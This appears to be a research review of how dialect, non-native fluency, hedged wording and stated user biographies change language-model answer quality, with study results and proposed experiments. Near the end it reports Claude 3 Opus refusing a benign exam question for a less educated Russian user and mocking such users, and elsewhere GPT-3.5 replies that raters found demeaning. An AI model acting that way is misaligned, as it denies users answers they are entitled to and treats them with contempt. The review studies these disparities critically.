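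For instruction tuning, the more relevant comparison would use the gradient of the answer alone. Given a standard prompt *x*, its dialect version *x̃* and the same answer *y*, a researcher would compare

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\,|\,x) \quad\text{and}\quad \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\,|\,\tilde{x})$$

If these pointed in nearly the same direction, standard prompts would teach the model much of what it needs for dialect prompts. Yang did not measure this.

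### Reward models and the remaining loss

The table shows Yang's results for ten reward models on each task. A positive figure means the same answer scored higher when it followed the standard version of a problem.

| Task | Average difference in score |
|---|---|
| Coding | +0.43 |
| Math | +0.04 |
| Logic | −0.08 |
| Planning | −0.14 |

All the differences were small relative to the spread of the scores, and the difference for math was not statistically significant. The direction also depended on which model the reward model was built from. One built from a base version of Llama favored standard prompts by 0.41, while one built from the instruction-tuned version favored dialect prompts by 0.19. Individual words did not explain the pattern. When the reward models scored single tokens as answers to a fixed question, tokens found only in dialect text scored higher on average than those found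 only in standard text.

A reward model that consistently scored African American English lower would not behave like this. The shifts might also cancel out in preference tuning, so the ranking errors that Mire and colleagues found matter more for training.

Across nine chat models, African American English lowered accuracy on reasoning problems by 3.09 points, while random typing errors and translation into other languages lowered it by 0.04 to 1.23 points. A general weakness with unfamiliar text is therefore unlikely to explain the whole loss, at least on these problems.

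Yang found differences at every training stage and argues that the disadvantage accumulates at each one. These differences may not all contribute to the accuracy loss, because a model could predict dialect less well and still answer dialect prompts just as accurately. Yang trained no models and acknowledges that the experiments therefore cannot identify where the disparities arise.

### How far preference tuning reaches

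Even a strong bias in a reward model may not affect the chat model. Ryan and colleagues gave Starling's reward model 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and filled in each of 181 countries as the answer. On average, it ranked the United States above every other country except Morocco. For the countries in a 2017 Gallup poll of Americans, its ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with the poll's.

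The Starling chat model did not pick up this ranking. When the researchers ranked countries by the probability each chat model assigned to the answers, Starling's ranking stayed close to those of other models built on Mistral. They suggest that Starling's preference tuning included few questions of this kind, so the reward model had little chance to influence it. If so, a reward model's errors on dialect prompts would do little damage when such prompts are rare in the tuning data, but tuning would also do little to improve the answers to them.

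Dialect prompts seem to be rare. In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) ran dialect detectors on the preference data for two open models and flagged 0.81% and 0.64% of the prompts. The detectors tend to flag too many user requests, so the true shares may be lower.

The same researchers followed ten open model families through every training stage, but they measured how much the models mirror users' varieties of English, not how good their answers are. On their scale, 0 means that a model writes the same way to everyone, and 1 means that its answers differ as much as the users' requests do. For British spelling, one 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.17 as a base model, 0.12 after instruction tuning and 0.06 after preference tuning. For African American English, the same model scored only 0.02 as a base model and close to zero after instruction tuning. But when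 asked to answer in the user's variety, the preference-tuned model used features of African American English at 57% of the rate in authentic text. Post-training had weakened the model's already slight tendency to mirror users unprompted, but left its ability to do so largely intact.

Kou and colleagues found that preference tuning favored matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American English and Singlish in all ten model families, after adjusting for how likely each answer was before tuning. The effect was small, and their preregistered analysis was conclusive for only two families. It is also hard to tell whether prestige is the reason, because the comparison is between spelling in the first pair and grammar in the second.

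The same training stage can have different effects in different models. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) describes a bias towards harmless options that rose sharply during preference tuning in one version of OLMo 3, an open model. That version had learned from comparisons of chat answers. Another version, which went through the same stages but learned from comparisons of reasoning, did not acquire the bias. The data used at a stage may therefore matter more than the stage itself, and this would also fit the different results for Yi and Mistral.

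### Changes in facts and opinions

Several studies find that post-training makes models more American in other respects. For *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) wrote 44 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as the legal drinking age, but which never name one, and had them translated into 12 languages. They compared base models with their tuned versions, giving both three solved examples because the base models needed them to do the task.

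For questions in languages other than English, tuned models gave the American answer more often than base models did, beyond what chance overlap between countries' answers would produce. But they generally showed less bias toward some countries over others that share the same language, such as Spain and Honduras.

Both changes may come from models listing more answers. When asked in Korean for the country's phone code, one model gave the codes for South Korea, the United States and Japan. The test counts an American answer anywhere in a response, so a model that lists more countries will tend to score as more American. The more a model's number of answers grew, the more its American bias tended to rise (a correlation of 0.95). The link with the fall in regional bias was weaker and not statistically significant. Across all 32 models tested, 17.5% of responses added an American answer to a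 correct local one, and 6.5% made the more serious error of replacing the local answer with the American one.

Opinions can also shift between a base model and its chat version. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) had seven pairs of base and chat models judge which of two countries had behaved more justifiably in a dispute. Alibaba's base model was neutral about China, while its chat version favored China with odds of about 18 to 1. Bladon and Bent note that the base models may hold preferences that the test does not draw out, as in the guessing game. Surveys of models are also noisy. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) found that in 42% of model-question pairs, random variation and changes in prompt wording together exceeded the differences between models.

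A test of whether fluency or dialect affects the quality of answers has to keep the request the same and change how the user writes it. The tests above change the country or the subject, so even a perfectly measured shift in facts or opinions would not establish that effect. For example, a tuned model might quote Ohio law to a tenant in Lagos and still correctly interpret everything written by a tenant in Ohio who uses African American English.

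### The experiment that would settle it

None of these studies trains one base model repeatedly on prompts that differ only in fluency or dialect, though the materials for such an experiment are available. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) uses a version of OLMo 3 because its base model, instruction data and training pipeline are all public, which lets researchers trace a bias to a training stage.

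An experiment could start from that base model and 100,000 instruction examples. People would rewrite 10,000 of the prompts, and every run would use the same tasks, answers and training settings.

| Training run | The 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged |
| Paraphrase control | Reworded in Standard American English |
| Dialect | Written by speakers of African American English |
| Fluency | Written by learners of English |

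The answers would stay in standard English, so any difference between the runs could not come from one model having learned to write in dialect. The paraphrase control would show whether any variety in wording helps. As in the proposed reward-model test, the writers would have to confirm that the meaning had not changed.

Let *Q_T(w)* be the quality of a model's answers to test requests in wording *w* after training run *T*. The effect of the dialect prompts on the gap is

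$$\big[Q_{\text{dialect}}(\text{standard})-Q_{\text{dialect}}(\text{AAE})\big]-\big[Q_{\text{control}}(\text{standard})-Q_{\text{control}}(\text{AAE})\big]$$

where AAE is African American English. If the control model scored 70% on standard requests and 64% on dialect ones, and the dialect-trained model scored 70% and 68%, the effect would be 2 − 6 = −4 points. A result near zero would suggest that the wording of these prompts matters little, at least at that dose. The same formula works for fluency, with learners' prompts in place of dialect.

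To compare the stages, researchers would vary the fluency and style of the prompts in instruction tuning alone, in preference tuning alone, in both and in neither. In preference tuning, they would change only the prompt, keeping the same pair of answers and the same judgment of which is better.

A narrower gap would show that different prompts could have prevented some of the harm, but not that the original prompts created the gap, because post-training can also repair a weakness left by pretraining. To tell which stage created the gap, researchers would need a test that the base model can pass, such as one that provides solved examples and offers a choice between two answers. *DiaLLM* assumes that post-training can only bring out knowledge of a dialect that the model already has. If dialect prompts made no difference, another run with more dialect text in pretraining would test that assumption.

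Kou and colleagues came closest to this design. They repeated the preference tuning of a small OLMo model, adding pairs in which the preferred answer was in African American English or Singlish and the rejected one was in standard English. Control runs received equal numbers of standard pairs. Adding up to 20,000 pairs, or 14% of the total, did not increase mirroring on dialect features left out of the added pairs. Adding 60,000, or a third of the total, increased it in all four runs, but the increase in one run was at least three times as large as in any other.

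That experiment changed which answers the model learned to prefer and measured mirroring, so it does not show whether dialect prompts improve answer quality. It does show the value of testing several doses and repeating each run. A single run with 1% dialect prompts could find no effect even if a larger share would narrow the gap.

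## Answer quality for people who write less fluent English

A learner's request may contain everything a helper needs, but in broken English: "My landlord in Ohio still hold my deposite. What I should write to him?" Or the learner may lack the words to include it all: "Landlord bad, he keep money. What I do?" The second request leaves out the state, the deposit and the need for a written message, so even a patient human would answer it worse. Poor answers to requests like the second don't show that a model reads learners' English badly.

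To separate the two problems, someone could put the thin request into fluent English without adding any information. If *Q* is the quality of the answer, the total loss splits into two parts:

$$Q_{\text{full, fluent}}-Q_{\text{thin, disfluent}}=\big[Q_{\text{full, fluent}}-Q_{\text{thin, fluent}}\big]+\big[Q_{\text{thin, fluent}}-Q_{\text{thin, disfluent}}\big]$$

The first bracket is the loss in answer quality from missing information, and the second is the loss from wording. If the three prompts received answers rated 4.2, 3.8 and 3.6, missing information would account for two thirds of the total loss. Training on more prompts from learners might teach a model to interpret their English, but it would still have to ask the user for missing details.

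### Real requests at controlled levels of fluency

The largest study of fluency is *Lost in Translation*, for which Zhou and colleagues built a dataset called FABLE. They started with WildChat and ShareLM, two collections of real conversations with chat models, and kept only the first prompt of each. They then selected prompts for five kinds of writing task: arguments and summaries, editing, personal writing, translation, and fiction. About 62,000 of the remaining prompts were in Chinese.

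One language model translated each Chinese prompt into good English, as a reference. Another translated the prompts with five writing skills each set to a level from 1 to 4: content, organization, vocabulary, language use and mechanics. The researchers requested ten random combinations of levels for each prompt, plus four in which every skill had the same level. After removing faulty output, they had 190,911 variants. A variant at the lowest level begins "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate". The most fluent version of the same prompt has "is going to introduce Chinese cuisine to classmates". Both then ask for a reply email of about 120 words that recommends a dish.

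The researchers gave the same random sample of 5,000 variants to 34 open-weight models with 0.8 billion to 70 billion parameters. A language model then rated each answer from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good). The researchers gave this rating model the reference translation instead of the variant, so clumsy English in the prompt could not bias the ratings. But if a variant left out a detail from the reference translation, the tested model could lose points for not addressing it.

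### How large the effect is

Zhou and colleagues estimated the effect of each skill with a regression:

$$\text{quality}=a+\sum_{k} b_k\,s_k+d\,\log_{10}(\text{size})+\text{controls}$$

Here *s_k* is the prompt's score for skill *k* (content, vocabulary, language use or mechanics), *b_k* is the effect of one extra point in that skill, and size is the model's parameter count in billions. The controls are prompt length, answer length and model family. Each extra point in a skill went with an increase of 0.04 to 0.14 in answer quality, and the effects were larger for content and mechanics than for vocabulary and language use. A tenfold increase in model size went with an increase of about 0.21.

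The table converts these estimates into model sizes. The four effects in the third row range from 0.04 to 0.14.

| Change | Gain in quality | Equivalent increase in model size |
|---|---|---|
| One point in one skill | 0.04 to 0.14 | 1.6 to 4.6 times |
| Two points in one skill | 0.08 to 0.28 | 2.4 to 22 times |
| Two points in all four skills | 0.52 to 0.92 | More than the whole range tested |
| From the smallest model to the largest | 0.41 | 88 times |

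By this estimate, a weak writer using the largest model could get worse answers than a strong writer using the smallest. The comparison sounds dramatic partly because model size makes little difference on this scale. Even a difference of 0.92 is less than the distance between "average" and "good". The formula also assumes that a writer who moves from 1 to 2 gains as much as one who moves from 3 to 4.

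Controlling for answer length could make the estimates too low. If thin prompts lead to short, unhelpful answers, holding length constant leaves part of that harm out of the estimates.

### What models copy from a prompt

Models rarely reproduced the errors in the prompts. Zhou and colleagues ran a grammar and spelling checker on the answers and found little relation between a prompt's fluency and the number of errors in the answer. But prompts with weaker content, organization or vocabulary got answers that scored lower on writing skills.

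They did not test why, but post-training offers a plausible explanation. Nearly all the example answers used in instruction tuning have standard spelling, however the prompt is spelled. This would fit the results of Zheng and colleagues, who got fluent answers from instruction-tuned models after breaking up every word of the prompt. Good answers vary much more in vocabulary and organization. Simple words often suit a simple question, and a letter based on a user's list of points will probably follow the order of the list. Training therefore does less to move a model's answers away from the prompt's vocabulary and organization.

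A thin prompt may get a thin answer because it gives the model less to develop, rather than because the model mirrors the prompt. The evidence for mirroring also comes from only three models, and the regression behind it did not control for length or type of task.

### Comparing different requests

Missing information is most likely to affect the content score. For level 1, the translating model's instructions described ideas that were "vague, off-topic, or insufficient to evaluate". The model seems to have followed these instructions only loosely. People who checked 100 translations rated them 4.13 out of 5 on average for keeping the original meaning, and the ratings were no lower when the instructions called for weak content.

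A bigger problem is that the main regression does not compare versions of the same request. The 5,000 variants come from thousands of different requests, and the regression has no term for the request. One user may ask for a poem about autumn, while another describes the characters and plot of a story. The second prompt would probably score higher for content however fluent its English, and its answer might be better because the user gave more detail.

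The regression seems to use a judge's ratings of the finished prompts instead of the randomly assigned levels, which would solve this problem. Zhou and colleagues dropped organization from the formula because the other predictors accounted for more than 80% of its variation, and levels assigned mostly at random would not be so strongly related. FABLE has several variants of many requests, so it should be possible to compare variants of the same request directly.

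The researchers ran a second analysis on pairs of Chinese prompts with similar but not identical meanings, translated at different levels of fluency. It used the same three models as the mirroring test. Better content, vocabulary and mechanics were still associated with better answers. Organization had almost no effect, and better language use was associated with slightly worse answers. Results also varied by task. In fiction writing, for example, richer vocabulary in the prompt was associated with worse answers.

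Of the five skills, mechanics has the most convincing effect. The effect appears in both analyses, and misspellings usually don't change how much a user is requesting. The results for language use provide little evidence that better grammar alone leads to better answers.

The automatic ratings add some uncertainty. On 100 answers, the quality judge's scores correlated at 0.55 with the average of two people's scores. Random errors in the judge's scores would only make the estimates less precise, but a consistent preference would bias them. If the judge gives elaborate answers higher scores, as many reward models do, and detailed prompts produce elaborate answers, the estimated effect of content will be too large.

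### How a typo can spoil a correctly spelled answer

A model can misread a prompt and still answer without spelling mistakes. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added a typo to 10% of the words in reading, common-sense and math questions, either replacing a letter with one next to it on the keyboard or swapping two adjacent letters.

| Model | No typos | Neighbouring key | Swapped letters |
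|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 55.0% | 53.9% |

The GPT-5.4 results are less precise than the others because they cover only 100 questions from each of the four tests. Still, reasoning before answering made the accuracy losses larger. Adding filler such as "um" hardly changed the accuracy of the open-weight models, and spell-checking the typos first did not reliably restore the lost accuracy.

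The proposed explanation is that a typo breaks a familiar word into rare tokens, which then take up too much of the model's attention. In one test, replacing the internal representations of the damaged tokens with those of similar undamaged ones raised accuracy on 100 math problems from 42% to 52%, compared with 80% for the original text. Another test, on 500 math problems, gave less clear results. Llama scored 69.4% on the original text, 66.2% with padding added, 64.2% with neighbouring-key errors and 68.2% with swapped letters. The swapped letters broke up about as many words as the neighbouring-key errors but did less harm than the padding.

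Typing errors in numbers accounted for most of the failures on math problems. A wrong digit can change the question, and no reader could tell which number the writer meant. So even typing errors sometimes remove information instead of just making it harder to read.

### Errors in translation instructions

Translation allows a cleaner test because researchers can add errors to the instruction without changing the rest of the prompt. Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2025) did this in *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, using four instructions, six models and three language pairs. They left the language names and the text to translate intact, so the models always had the information they needed.

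The table shows the correlation between translation quality and how similar the altered instruction was to the original. A correlation of 1 would mean that quality fell steadily as errors accumulated.

| Errors in the instruction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.77 |
| Phonetic spelling ("Tranzlate thees") | 0.75 |
| Casual wording with misspellings | 0.65 |
| Common misspellings | 0.49 |
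| Learners' phrasing with misspellings | 0.44 |
| Casual wording | 0.44 |
| Learners' phrasing | 0.18 |

These figures show how consistently quality fell, but not by how much. As in FABLE, spelling mattered more than awkward phrasing. Learners' phrasing even improved the translations with one of the four instructions. The choice of instruction also mattered more than most realistic errors. A learner might therefore gain more from a good template than from a grammar check, though learners may be less likely to know which templates work.

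When Schmidtová and colleagues read the lowest-scoring output, they found that most models still translated about as well as before. The models lost points for adding text around the translation, such as the name of the language or a copy of the original sentence. A person could ignore the extra text, but it counted as an error in the automatic scoring. The exception was GPT-4o-mini, whose lower scores more often reflected worse translations.

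Models frequently translated correctly even when the instruction was too garbled for a person to read. Translation is easy to guess as the task when a prompt contains two language names and a sentence. A tenant who wants a letter to a landlord gives no such clues, so these results may understate how much errors in a prompt harm answers to open-ended requests. The errors were also synthetic, like those in FABLE.

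### Prompts by native and non-native speakers

In an earlier study, *Native Design Bias*, Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2024) recruited 124 native and non-native English speakers to write prompts. For many of the tasks, participants saw the answer a model should give and wrote a prompt meant to produce it. The researchers tested five models on the final dataset of 12,519 participant texts.

On questions with an objectively correct answer, the models' accuracy for native and non-native speakers differed by no more than about one percentage point. GPT-4o got 94% right for native speakers and 93% for non-native speakers. The difference was statistically significant for GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and a small Qwen model.

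On other tasks, non-native speakers did better. When participants wrote food reviews to match a given rating, GPT-4o recovered the rating 84% of the time for non-native speakers and 77% for native speakers. The models tended to rate native speakers' reviews as more positive than the writers intended. Non-native speakers also scored higher overall on tasks that required a longer text, but this is weak evidence that they got better answers. The score measured overlap with the model's answer to the task's original wording, and non-native speakers stayed closer to that wording in one of these tasks.

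The researchers then told the models whether the user was a native English speaker, which is a simpler version of experiments that give the model a biography of the user. Sonnet's accuracy for non-native speakers fell from 87% to 63%, partly because it answered some questions in Spanish, French or Indonesian. It also scored 63% when the researchers falsely labeled native speakers as non-native, so the label rather than the writing caused the drop. GPT-4o's accuracy for correctly labeled non-native speakers stayed at 93%.

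Most participants rated their English at C1 or C2, the two highest levels of the European scale for language learners. The researchers also discarded texts by people who had misunderstood the task. The study therefore suggests that advanced speakers lose little answer quality, but it provides almost no evidence about beginners.

### Simulated beginners and commercial models

In *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) rewrote standard test questions to imitate the English of beginners with eight different first languages. Separately, they added typos to the original questions. The table shows results for the two larger models they tested, with scores for learner English averaged over the eight languages.

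| Test | GPT-5.2: original | Learner English | Severe typos | DeepSeek-V3.2: original | Learner English | Severe typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 85.7% | 70.4% | 80.8% | 83.6% | 67.2% | 77.3% |
| Precise instructions (IFEval) | 78.4% | 64.3% | 52.9% | 74.7% | 74.1% | 55.5% |
| Wins against a reference answer (AlpacaFarm) | 92.2% | 85.8% | 91.4% | 79.2% | 69.8% | 71.1% |
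| Conversation score (MT-Bench) | 4.40 | 3.93 | 4.18 | 4.11 | 3.92 | 3.87 |

Two of the effects are close to zero. Learner English lowered DeepSeek's score on precise instructions by only 0.6 points, and severe typos lowered GPT-5.2's score against the reference answers by less than one point. In conversation, learner English and typos together lowered GPT-5.2's score by more than the sum of their separate effects, which matters because many real learners make both kinds of error.

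The large losses on exam questions are harder to interpret, because the rewriting may have removed information. The tool that rewrote the questions, described in *Trans-EnV* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), uses one language model to add typical features of learners' English and another to check that the meaning survives. People who reviewed a sample of the approved rewrites found that about one in six had changed the meaning. In one example, "Joe has twice as many cars as Robert" became "Joe has twice many car Robert".

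Lee and colleagues also tested seven models on WinoGrande, where each question has two possible answers and the correct one often depends on a single word. The models scored 70% to 91% on the original questions but only 38% to 47% on versions rewritten in beginner English, below the 50% expected from guessing. Difficulty with learners' English should not push a model below that level, so some rewrites probably changed the correct answer or left the models unable to choose one.

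The differences between first languages support the same conclusion. On math problems, Liu and colleagues found the largest losses for simulated speakers of Arabic, Spanish, Portuguese and Russian. These are the only four of the eight languages for which the tool's rules can drop both subjects and prepositions, which often show who has what. Lee and colleagues suggest instead that models do better with learners whose first language is common in pretraining text. But they counted text in those languages, not English written by their speakers.

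However, missing information can't explain every loss. GPT-5.2 lost 14 points on the precise instructions and DeepSeek lost almost nothing, although both received the same prompts in learner English. DeepSeek followed the rewritten prompts about as well as the originals, so they evidently kept enough information, and much of GPT-5.2's loss probably came from how it handled the wording.

A medical study also found an accuracy gap when the facts were available. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (Singh, Deka and Chennareddy, 2026) used a language model to retell 1,000 exam cases in a clinician's voice and in two patients' voices. Three physicians reviewed 100 of the cases and found no missing facts. Twelve open models were 9.6 points less accurate with the patients' versions. The gap was still 6.8 points on the 84 patients' versions that happened to include the entire original case. The patients'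 versions were longer and added details, so voice may not be the only cause of the gap. They also weren't written in learners' English.

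## Answer quality across dialects, registers and stated backgrounds

A language model may give a tenant who asks for a letter a worse answer if she writes in African American English or hedges her request ("Maybe we could put a letter together, if that's okay?"). It may also do so if she words the request exactly as another tenant does but first mentions that she left school at 14 and grew up in a Russian village. Researchers report all three results as bias against groups of users, but the remedies differ. More varied training prompts might help a model interpret dialect or hedging, but they would not obviously help if the model understood the request and gave a worse answer because of the user's stated background.

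### Replies rated by native speakers

In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024), Fleisig, Smith and colleagues collected informal messages in ten varieties of English: Standard American, Standard British, African American, Indian, Irish, Jamaican, Kenyan, Nigerian, Scottish and Singaporean. GPT-3.5 Turbo replied to about 50 messages in each variety, and native speakers rated some of the replies on five-point scales. The table compares the average ratings for the two standard varieties with those for the other eight.

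| Quality of GPT-3.5's replies | Eight other varieties compared with the standards |
|---|---|
| Demeaning | 25% higher |
| Stereotyping | 19% higher |
| Condescending | 15% higher |
| Understood the message | 9% lower |
| Natural | 8% lower |
| Respectful | 10% higher |

African American English was a partial exception, because raters did not find the replies to it more stereotyping than replies to the standard varieties. The replies also shifted towards American spelling. Distinctively American spellings appeared in 4% of the standard British messages and 33% of the replies to them.

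The researchers then told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to match the style of each message. When GPT-3.5 did this, its ratings rose by 9% for stereotyping and fell by 6% for comprehension. GPT-4's imitations scored 10% better than GPT-3.5's on comprehension but 18% worse on stereotyping. The increase in stereotyping was larger for the standard varieties (39%) than for the others (14%), so the gap between them narrowed mainly because speakers of standard varieties got worse replies. Fleisig and colleagues did not test GPT-4 without the instruction to imitate, so the ratings don't show how it treated dialect speakers by default.

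The study doesn't isolate the effect of dialect, because the messages also differed in content. The Indian, Nigerian and Kenyan texts were personal letters, the American and British ones were Reddit posts, and the Singaporean ones were text messages. Each variety also had its own raters, who may have judged condescension by different standards. The ratings are good evidence of how speakers experienced the replies, but raters of the other varieties might have scored the replies to standard English differently than the American and British raters did.

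### Newer models and dialect

Accuracy is easier to compare, because a question keeps its correct answer when someone rewrites it in dialect. Yang found losses of up to 5.7 points for African American English. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) reports larger losses for three smaller models, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2B. The researchers converted questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English into Singaporean or African American English. Accuracy fell by 5 to 16 points on yes-or-no reading questions and by 7 to 20 points on exam questions.

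Selecting questions in this way exaggerates the loss. Say that a model knows the answers to 60% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, for an overall accuracy of 70%. Of every 70 correct answers, 10 are lucky guesses. If any change in wording makes the model guess again, it will get only 2.5 of those 10 right the second time:

$$\frac{60+2.5}{70}\approx 0.89$$

Accuracy on the selected questions would fall by 11 points even if dialect made no difference. Guessing doesn't explain the whole result, because average accuracy over all the questions also fell, though by less.

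Models released after GPT-4 still imitate African American English poorly. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) compared Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 2 27B with collections of text by speakers of the dialect. The models used its grammar differently from native speakers and reproduced stereotypes. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) used 100 excerpts from real conversations to test whether Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini could identify five grammatical features and write the next turn. Models that could detect the dialect did not reliably use it. This is not necessarily bad service, since many speakers prefer replies in standard English.

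Prejudice against dialect speakers has also persisted. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, nine of ten models associated African American English with more negative adjectives when the writer was a potential neighbor, and all ten did when the writer was a potential roommate. A model with these associations might still answer dialect speakers well. None of these newer studies repeats the native-speaker ratings of condescension and demeaning content, so they don't show whether those problems have eased since GPT-3.5.

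### Hedged and direct requests

Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, studied differences in register that earlier research had linked to gender. They took 427 real prompts from WildChat, of which 200 asked for emails, 200 for job applications and 27 for resignation letters. GPT-4 rewrote each prompt in two ways. One version made greater use of features found more often in women's writing, such as hedges, tag questions ("isn't it?"), expressive adjectives and "we" instead of "I". The other was more direct, as men's writing tends to be. One direct prompt was "Compose an email to schedule a Mid-year review with your team", and its counterpart was "Let's compose an email together to arrange our mid-year appraisal with our team".

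The researchers gave both versions to GPT-4, Gemma 2 27B, Mistral 7B and a small Llama model. Hedged prompts tended to get answers with shorter words and simpler sentences, most clearly for emails and job applications. They also got less formal answers from GPT-4. On a formality measure based on parts of speech, its emails scored 60.2, compared with 63.1 for the other version, and its job applications scored 66.0, compared with 67.7. Answer length differed clearly only in GPT-4's emails.

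These differences are small. The table shows averages from a follow-up experiment in which each prompt also named the person who would sign the document.

| Measure | Emails: hedged prompt | Emails: direct prompt | Job applications: hedged prompt | Job applications: direct prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 201 | 212 | 284 | 284 |
| Letters per word | 4.9 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 5.4 |
| US school grade needed to read it | 9.6 | 9.9 | 13.3 | 13.7 |
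| Reading ease (higher is easier) | 53 | 51 | 34 | 31 |

Hedged prompts lowered the reading level by less than half a school grade, and the differences in word count were not statistically significant.

People also rated the hedged prompts as less natural, giving them an average of 3.35 on a five-point scale of how real they seemed, compared with 4.33 for the direct versions and 4.37 for genuine prompts. One hedged request for a sailing instructor's cover letter ends "It's our responsibility to make her stand out, after all," which few women would write to a chatbot. The experiment tested prompts that contain many of these features at once, so its results may overstate the effect of the occasional "maybe" in real requests.

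### Are the models just mirroring?

Van Koevering and Field tested whether GPT-4's answers differed because the model mirrored the prompt's style, for example by answering a simpler prompt in simpler text. They checked how well each measure of a prompt, such as its reading ease, predicted the same measure of the answer. The prompt explained at most 34% of the variation in complexity between answers, and at most 8% of the variation in formality, politeness and confidence, so they concluded that mirroring could not account for the differences.

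I don't think these percentages rule it out. Most of the variation between answers comes from the tasks, and the difference between hedged and direct prompts explains very little of it. If two equally large groups of answers differ by *d* standard deviations, the share of the variation that the difference explains is

$$R^2=\frac{d^2}{d^2+4}$$

A difference of 0.3 standard deviations would explain only about 2% of the variance, so mirroring that explains 8% could account for the whole difference. For emails, the direct prompts were about 15 points more formal than the hedged ones, and the answers to them were about 3 points more formal, which is consistent with partial mirroring.

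Politeness is better evidence against simple mirroring. The hedged prompts contained at least seven times as many politeness markers as the direct ones, but the answers were about equally polite. The researchers also checked whether the answers were simpler because GPT-4 had copied hedges and similar features into them. Such copying explained only part of the difference, and only for a few measures.

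In the follow-up experiment, each prompt ended with an instruction such as "Sign off as Mary", using common men's and women's names. The names had no significant effect on the measures. Van Koevering and Field still suggest that models may treat register as a stand-in for gender, because both were easiest to detect in the same layer of the Llama model. But a layer can hold many unrelated pieces of information, and these two seemed to be largely separate. If the model were reacting to gender, a woman's name should also have made some difference. The results fit better with a reaction to the wording itself, although a sign-off is a fairly weak clue to who is writing.

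### When simpler text is worse

A lower reading level is often an improvement. A landlord is more likely to act on a letter that is easy to understand, and most work emails don't need long words. But a cover letter that sounds too casual might hurt an applicant's chances of getting a senior job. Before calling the simpler answers worse, researchers would need to have readers judge whether each document suits its purpose.

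In a preliminary test, Van Koevering and Field had GPT-4 compare 105 pairs of job applications and resignation letters it had written, with one letter in each pair answering a direct prompt and the other a hedged prompt. When asked which author seemed more competent, GPT-4 chose the answer to the direct prompt 25 times and the answer to the hedged prompt 11 times, and called 67 pairs a tie. This suggests a slight disadvantage for users who hedge, but GPT-4 might favor elaborate writing, as many reward models do.

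Some of the measured difference may come from the text that introduces the documents. In the researchers' example, the answer to the hedged prompt opens with a friendly offer to help and then gives a draft, while the answer to the direct prompt starts with the email. The measures seem to cover the whole answer, so a chatty introduction would make it score as simpler and less formal even if the email were identical. Such an introduction is also a reasonable response to someone who asks to write an email "together".

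### Telling the model who is asking

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short biography before each question and left the question unchanged. One biography introduces a Harvard-trained neuroscientist from Boston. Another begins "Hello, my name is Alexei. I come from small village in Russia". The researchers used 1,000 science exam questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions, all multiple choice.

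On the questions about misconceptions, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B were all less accurate when given a biography of a less educated user or a non-native speaker than when given no biography. The science results varied more. The table shows accuracy on the science questions with four biographies written to separate the effect of education from that of country.

| Model | No biography | US, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, more educated | Iran, less educated |
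|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2% | 95.4% | 96.2% | 96.0% | 95.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6% | 94.1% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 69.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7% | 67.4% | 74.3% | 77.0% | 66.0% |

Only Claude's results fit the idea that disadvantages add up. Claude lost little for a less educated American or an educated Iranian, but 26 points for an Iranian with little schooling. Llama lost 21 points for the educated American, more than for the less educated one, which suggests that much of its loss came from having any biography in the prompt. GPT-4 barely changed with these biographies, but it lost 2 to 3 points each for the United States, Iran and China with another set of less educated biographies.

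Country mattered less for educated users. When given biographies based on those of real PhD students, Claude was less accurate for Iranian students. For Chinese students, it was as accurate on science questions as it was with no biography, and slightly more accurate on questions about misconceptions.

Claude also failed to choose an answer 10.9% of the time for less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% for users with no biography and 3.0% for less educated Americans. GPT-4 and Llama stayed below 2%. When the researchers read these failures, they found condescending or mocking language in 44% of Claude's responses to less educated users. For example, when asked how to beat inflation, Claude wrote, "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters".

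In that answer, Claude seems to be playing the person in the biography, possibly because the prompt contained only a first-person introduction and a question. Role-play doesn't explain every failure. One question was which type of bomb releases a much larger share of its energy as heat than conventional bombs do. Claude refused to tell the Russian villager and offered to talk about fishing instead, but it answered the same question when there was no biography. The user gets no usable answer whether Claude role-plays or refuses.

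The questions never changed, so these losses can't come from trouble reading an unusually worded question. Some of the biographies are in dialect or broken English, and the models could have reacted partly to that wording. But the two Iranian biographies in the table use very similar language, mention the same hobbies and differ mainly in education, so Claude's lower accuracy for the less educated Iranian is hard to attribute to wording. The results are closer to those of Reusens and colleagues, who found that falsely labelling native speakers as non-native was enough to lower Claude Sonnet's accuracy.

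Poole-Dayan and colleagues published the final version of their paper in March 2026, but they kept the same three models, so the figures describe models from 2024.

### Biographies and dialects in the same experiment

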